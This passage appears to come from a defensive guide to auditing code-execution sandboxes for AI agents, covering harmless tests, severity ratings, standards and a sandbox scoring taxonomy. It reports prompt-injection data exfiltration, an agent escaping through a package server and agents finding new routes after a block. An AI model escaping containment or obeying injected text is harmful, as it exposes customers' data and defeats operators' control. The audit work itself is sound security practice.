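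A clean result may be luck if the service assigns sandboxes from a pool. With ten sandboxes and random assignment, each new session has a one in ten chance of getting the marked one. The auditor would need 29 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the marker, so marking all ten sandboxes first is quicker.

For QEMU, the test program lists the devices visible inside the guest and checks whether the guest can start its own virtual machines. It doesn't try to exploit a device, because that could crash the host, and a failed attempt wouldn't show that the device was safe.

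### The findings

The severity ratings in the example are judgements about how easily an attacker could use each fault and how much damage would follow.

| Anti-pattern | Evidence | Harmless test | Consequence | Severity | Repair | Proof of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt as barrier | Only the prompt and an optional proxy setting restrict outside connections | Fixed program sends a random word to the auditor's server | Injected text can send a customer's data out | High | Block traffic outside the container | The word no longer arrives, and analysis still works |
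| Trusted container | Job containers have the daemon's socket | Open the socket and close it | Code can control the host and read every customer's files | Critical | Remove the socket, draw charts in a separate service, and run jobs in microVMs | Code can't reach the daemon, charts still work, and each job has its own kernel |
| Persistent workspace | Files and packages stay for 30 days | Leave markers and look for them in the next session | One bad file can affect a customer's work for a month | Medium alone, high with daemon access | Start each session fresh and carry over only chosen files | Only the chosen files reappear |
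| Oversized hypervisor | Unneeded devices, and a fix that took 44 days | List devices from inside the guest | Hostile code has more ways to attack the host | Medium | Use Firecracker, or remove devices, confine QEMU and set an update deadline | The device list matches the job's needs, and the next fix arrives on time |

Without attacking anything, the auditor can confirm that each job has its own kernel. Linux generates a random identifier each time it starts. Ordinary containers on one host all show the same identifier, while jobs in separate microVMs show different ones.

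### How one weakness changes another's severity

A checklist's severity rating may not fit the system under audit. STIG Viewer's *The Docker socket must not be mounted inside any containers* (2024), an entry from a US defence checklist, rates the fault "medium" but warns that it gives full control of the host. That rating may be reasonable on a server where only the administrator's own reviewed software uses the socket. In the assistant, any customer's spreadsheet could influence code that reaches the socket, so the fault is critical.

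Access to the daemon also makes long-lived workspaces a more serious fault. Suppose customers create 48 workspaces a day. If each lasted an hour, about two would exist at any moment. With a life of 30 days, 1,440 exist at once, and code that controls the host can read them all. The difference is smaller if nobody notices the intruder, because the intruder can then copy each new workspace as it appears.

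Removing the socket therefore lowers two ratings immediately. The workspace finding returns to medium because a planted file can now affect only the customer who received it. The weak prompt's rating also falls because a successful injection no longer gives direct access to the host, though it can still send out that customer's data until the company blocks outbound traffic.

The QEMU finding becomes more urgent once the socket is removed. An attacker with the socket had no reason to spend hours trying to break out of a virtual machine, but without the socket, a flaw in QEMU may be the easiest way to reach the host.

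Credentials can reverse this order. If every large-job machine held a key to all customers' storage, an attacker could read the files without escaping the machine, and removing virtual devices wouldn't protect them. Cohen and Fogel argue that a microVM containing cloud credentials isn't meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials. That is true of the data the credentials unlock, but the microVM still protects the host and whatever else runs on it.

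### Retesting after repair

The auditor first repeats each test on an unrepaired copy to make sure it still detects the fault, then runs it on the repaired version. A test that passes on both versions is broken.

The auditor also looks for other routes to the same result, because OpenAI blocked one in July 2026 and its agents found another the next day. For the daemon, the retest covers network connections as well as the socket. It also covers the support page and the scheduled reports, which may start containers with older settings.

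The chart service needs its own test because it now has permission to start containers. It should accept numbers and labels but refuse any request that names a container image or a host folder. If it accepts such a request, the fault still exists, but in the chart service.

Tenable's copy of the benchmark lists the impact of removing the socket as "None", but removing it would break the assistant's charts, and a developer under pressure might put it back. The auditor therefore also checks during the retest that the charts still work.

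### Standards an auditor can use

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit security community, published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents, with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). According to TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, one item covers agents that run unsafe code without proper isolation or review, and another covers the misuse of inherited credentials. An auditor can use the list to explain why a fault matters, but it isn't a set of tests.

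OWASP has a separate AI Security Verification Standard for testing. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements at three levels, and OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems. An accompanying wiki suggests audit steps and evidence for each requirement.

A pass doesn't rule out a shared kernel, however. *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, an April 2026 version of the standard's chapter on agents, requires each tool to run in an isolated sandbox with only the file, network and system-call permissions it needs, and it accepts a container as a sandbox. If the company removed the socket and tightened the permissions, its job containers could pass without the hypervisor isolation that the UK's NCSC recommends.

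The *Application Container Security Guide*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2017, covers containers more broadly. According to NIST, its countermeasures apply to hardware, the host's operating system, the container runtime, images, registries (the servers that store images) and orchestrators such as Kubernetes. Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide* shows that the NIST guide also has sections on unrestricted network access and on mixing workloads of different sensitivity. NIST's guide is older than today's code interpreters, so the auditor has to add the questions about models and prompts.

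CIS benchmarks are much narrower and easier to automate. The consultancy Optiv recommends them for checking the runtime settings that NIST's guide discusses only in general terms. Checking Docker's settings against its benchmark would find the socket, but doesn't cover the model's prompt or the devices in a QEMU machine.

Some companies undergo audits against NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Open Security Architecture links agent isolation to that catalogue. For example, it treats keeping agents away from the orchestrator's interface as part of the rule that a system should have only the functions it needs. An auditor can then file the daemon finding under a control the company already tracks.

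### The agent sandbox taxonomy

None of these standards produces a score for comparing one sandbox with another. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which dates from March 2026, was an attempt to provide one. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a post by its creator, divides a sandbox's defences into seven layers:

1. Compute isolation: what separates the agent from the host.
2. Resource limits: how much processor time, memory and disk space it can use.
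3. File system: what it can read, change and delete.
4. Network: what it can contact.
5. Credentials: which secrets it can see or use.
6. Action governance: which operations it may perform with the access it has.
7. Observability and audit: what records it leaves.

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the restriction.
- 1: the code can ignore or get round it.
- 2: separate software enforces it, and the operator can change the rules.
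- 3: the kernel enforces it, and nobody can relax it during the session.
- 4: the processor's virtualization features enforce it, or the thing to protect isn't in the sandbox at all.

A second score, from 0 to 3, rates how finely the operator can adjust the control. The scores make uneven protection quick to spot. The sandbox service E2B gets 4 for compute isolation because it uses Firecracker, but 1 for credentials because the agent can read them. georgebuilds believes the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and says it gives a false sense of security.

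### Scoring the assistant on two layers

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's scoring guide, limits a layer's score to 1 if the code has any way to bypass the restriction. That rule determines both of the assistant's scores before repair.

| Layer | Before | Reason | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 1 | An ordinary container scores 2, but code can use the daemon to get out | 4 | Each job runs in a microVM |
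| File system | 1 | The container shows only one workspace, but code can use the daemon to mount others | 4 | Each session gets its own disk, with no host folders |

These scores cover only small jobs. Under the guide, scorers rate a product's strongest mode and add a note about its weakest. Since large jobs already ran in virtual machines, the company could have reported a 4 for compute isolation before repairing anything. Giving each place where code runs its own score avoids this.

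The taxonomy also misses two of the four anti-patterns. Its definition of a 4 gives a QEMU machine with every default device the same score as Firecracker. It doesn't count saved user files as a persistence threat, and a private disk scores 4 whether it lasts an hour or 30 days. The company could keep both faults and still show two 4s, but the device list and the marker test would reveal them.

A score's reliability also depends on its evidence. The guide calls a score preliminary if it is based on documents or source code, and verified only after hands-on testing. The difference matters because someone scoring AWS's AgentCore from its promise of "no external access" would have given its network a 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that the project inferred nearly all of its 26 product scores from documentation. The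 taxonomy is most useful as a list of questions, and the published scores are a starting point for checking a product's claims.

### Findings that turn out to be false

A scanner may report hostile code in an ordinary container even when the container runs inside a dedicated virtual machine, as in SandboxEscapeBench. Although the container is described accurately, the report is wrong about the danger to other customers. Before dropping the finding, the auditor checks that the machine serves only one customer, holds no credentials that work elsewhere, and is always rebuilt before passing to another customer. Even the daemon's socket may be acceptable there, because it controls only a machine that the customer's code is allowed to take over. If the company later puts two customers on each machine to save money, code that escapes one customer's container could endanger the other customer.

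The taxonomy project's testing program can also give misleading results. It runs inside a sandbox and checks each layer harmlessly, for example by opening a file for writing and closing it again. According to the guide, the program may fail to recognise a virtual machine with a standard kernel and score it 0 for compute isolation. It may also report a file as writable when AppArmor would have blocked the actual write.

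The program can also overrate a sandbox. A container with a read-only file system can score well on action governance even though no rule governs what the agent does with its tools. If the sandbox contains no credentials at the time of the test, the program gives no score for the credentials layer, and a hurried reader could mistake the missing score for a pass.

Linux distributions often add a security fix to an old version of a program without changing its main version number, so a scanner that relies on that number reports a flaw that is no longer there. The auditor checks the distribution's own records for the fix.

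A marker that reappears isn't always a fault. If the company promises to keep a customer's reports for 30 days, a file in the reports folder should still be there. A surviving package or background process is harder to justify, because it can run in a later session without anyone choosing to open it.

### What an audit can miss

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the test. Docker Sandboxes lost one of its network rules when a background service restarted, and a test before the restart would have found nothing wrong. The company can automate the harmless tests and run them after every release and restart. These tests catch only changes that affect their results, so whenever the company adds a feature, it should also repeat the search for places where code runs.

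An audit cannot rule out undisclosed flaws like Copy Fail, but it can estimate how much a new flaw would expose by examining what an attacker would find on the host after an escape.

Logs may not be enough to reconstruct an incident. Eykholt and colleagues found that systems didn't always record an agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it received. They add that monitoring usually stopped an agent only after it had acted, because developers didn't want to slow it down. TechRadar similarly criticizes the taxonomy for scoring whether logs exist but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. The auditor can measure this delay by triggering an agreed alarm during the harmless tests and timing the response.

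Outsiders have much less information to work with. The TechRadar article tried to score the OpenAI environment behind the Hugging Face attack from public disclosures, but found too little information to score most layers. A customer who buys an agent service is in a similar position and may have to require test results in the contract.

Vendors often fill the gap by auditing their rivals. grith's *We Audited the Security of 7 Open-Source AI Agents* relied largely on published flaws and other people's research. It concluded that all seven lacked a tool that checks each system call, the product grith was preparing to sell. It also reported that Cursor had no sandbox and that Claude Code had none by default.

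Cohen and Fogel, whose employer Pillar Security also sells protection for agents, wrote that Cursor limits writes to the workspace and blocks the network by default. They said Claude Code restricts both files and network traffic. They listed no known vulnerabilities for it, but grith named a 2025 flaw that had let hidden instructions send out a project's secrets. Some of these differences may come from the versions tested and from whether a reviewer counts optional features. A buyer can't tell without knowing the version, settings and test behind each entry, and should give little weight to a verdict that leaves them out.

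### Letting AI agents run the tests

An AI agent can repeat an audit's tests after every change and try far more combinations than a person has time for. It can also look in places the auditor wouldn't think of, as Trail of Bits' agent did with libslirp. For the invented assistant, an agent could search overnight for any route from a job to the host, including through the new chart service.

To check any success the agent claims, the auditor plants a secret phrase on the host, as in SandboxEscapeBench, and another in the second made-up customer's workspace. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because an agent with a 20% chance of finding a real route in each run would miss it in all of five independent runs about 33% of the time.

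Unlike the harmless tests, a search of this kind can crash machines or escape the test environment, so the test needs a stronger boundary than the product has. The test should run on separate hardware with invented data and no working credentials. The auditor copies in the packages it needs beforehand, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server with internet access. A firewall outside the test hardware allows only the connection to the model, and nothing inside can change its rules. Written instructions on what the agent may attack are useful, but the firewall must work even if the agent ignores them.

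The test should end automatically when it exceeds its limits on time, spending or computing power. OWASP's chapter on agents has the same rule for ordinary tools that exceed their quota. The TechRadar article proposes an automatic shutdown as the first line of defence and a safety officer who can also stop the system as the second. That order makes sense because an agent can do a lot of damage before a person reads the first alert.

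CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes seven independent layers of control around the company's own attacking agents and reports that no agent has escaped. This is a security vendor's account of its own system, and an escape nobody detected wouldn't appear in it. Before running an agent, an auditor can test the containment with a harmless program that tries to reach an outside server and then exceeds its time limit.

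When the test ends, the auditor saves the logs and destroys the machines. The agent's report may quote hostile text from the systems it examined, so the auditor should read the report as plain text and keep it away from any other agent with access to the company's files.
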